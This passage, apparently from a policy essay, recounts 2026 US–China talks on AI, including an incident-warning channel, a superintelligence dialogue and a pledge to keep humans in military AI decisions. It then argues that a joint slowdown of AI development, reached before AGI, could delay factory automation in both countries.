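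Talks with China moved faster than Ferguson's paper might have suggested. Officials from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At their summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

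On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next meeting between the US and Chinese leaders would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

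Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* noted that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and adds that the United States will keep restricting advanced chip sales to China.

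The disputes over chips remain unresolved. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

All of these proposals and agreements concern the development or military use of AI, and none limits how many robots or factories a country may build. They could still affect factories indirectly. If the United States and China both slowed their AI development by a year, both would start automating a year later, and neither would fall behind the other. That would be much easier to accept than holding back alone, as one country does in Binder's example.

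Such an agreement would also be easier to reach than one that limited factories directly, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models, while hundreds of thousands of firms own factories. But it would have to come before AGI. Once open-weight models could run a factory, slowing the leading developers would no longer keep manufacturers from automating.

The agreement on military decisions does not cover production, so an unattended factory could still make missiles even if a general has to approve each major strike.
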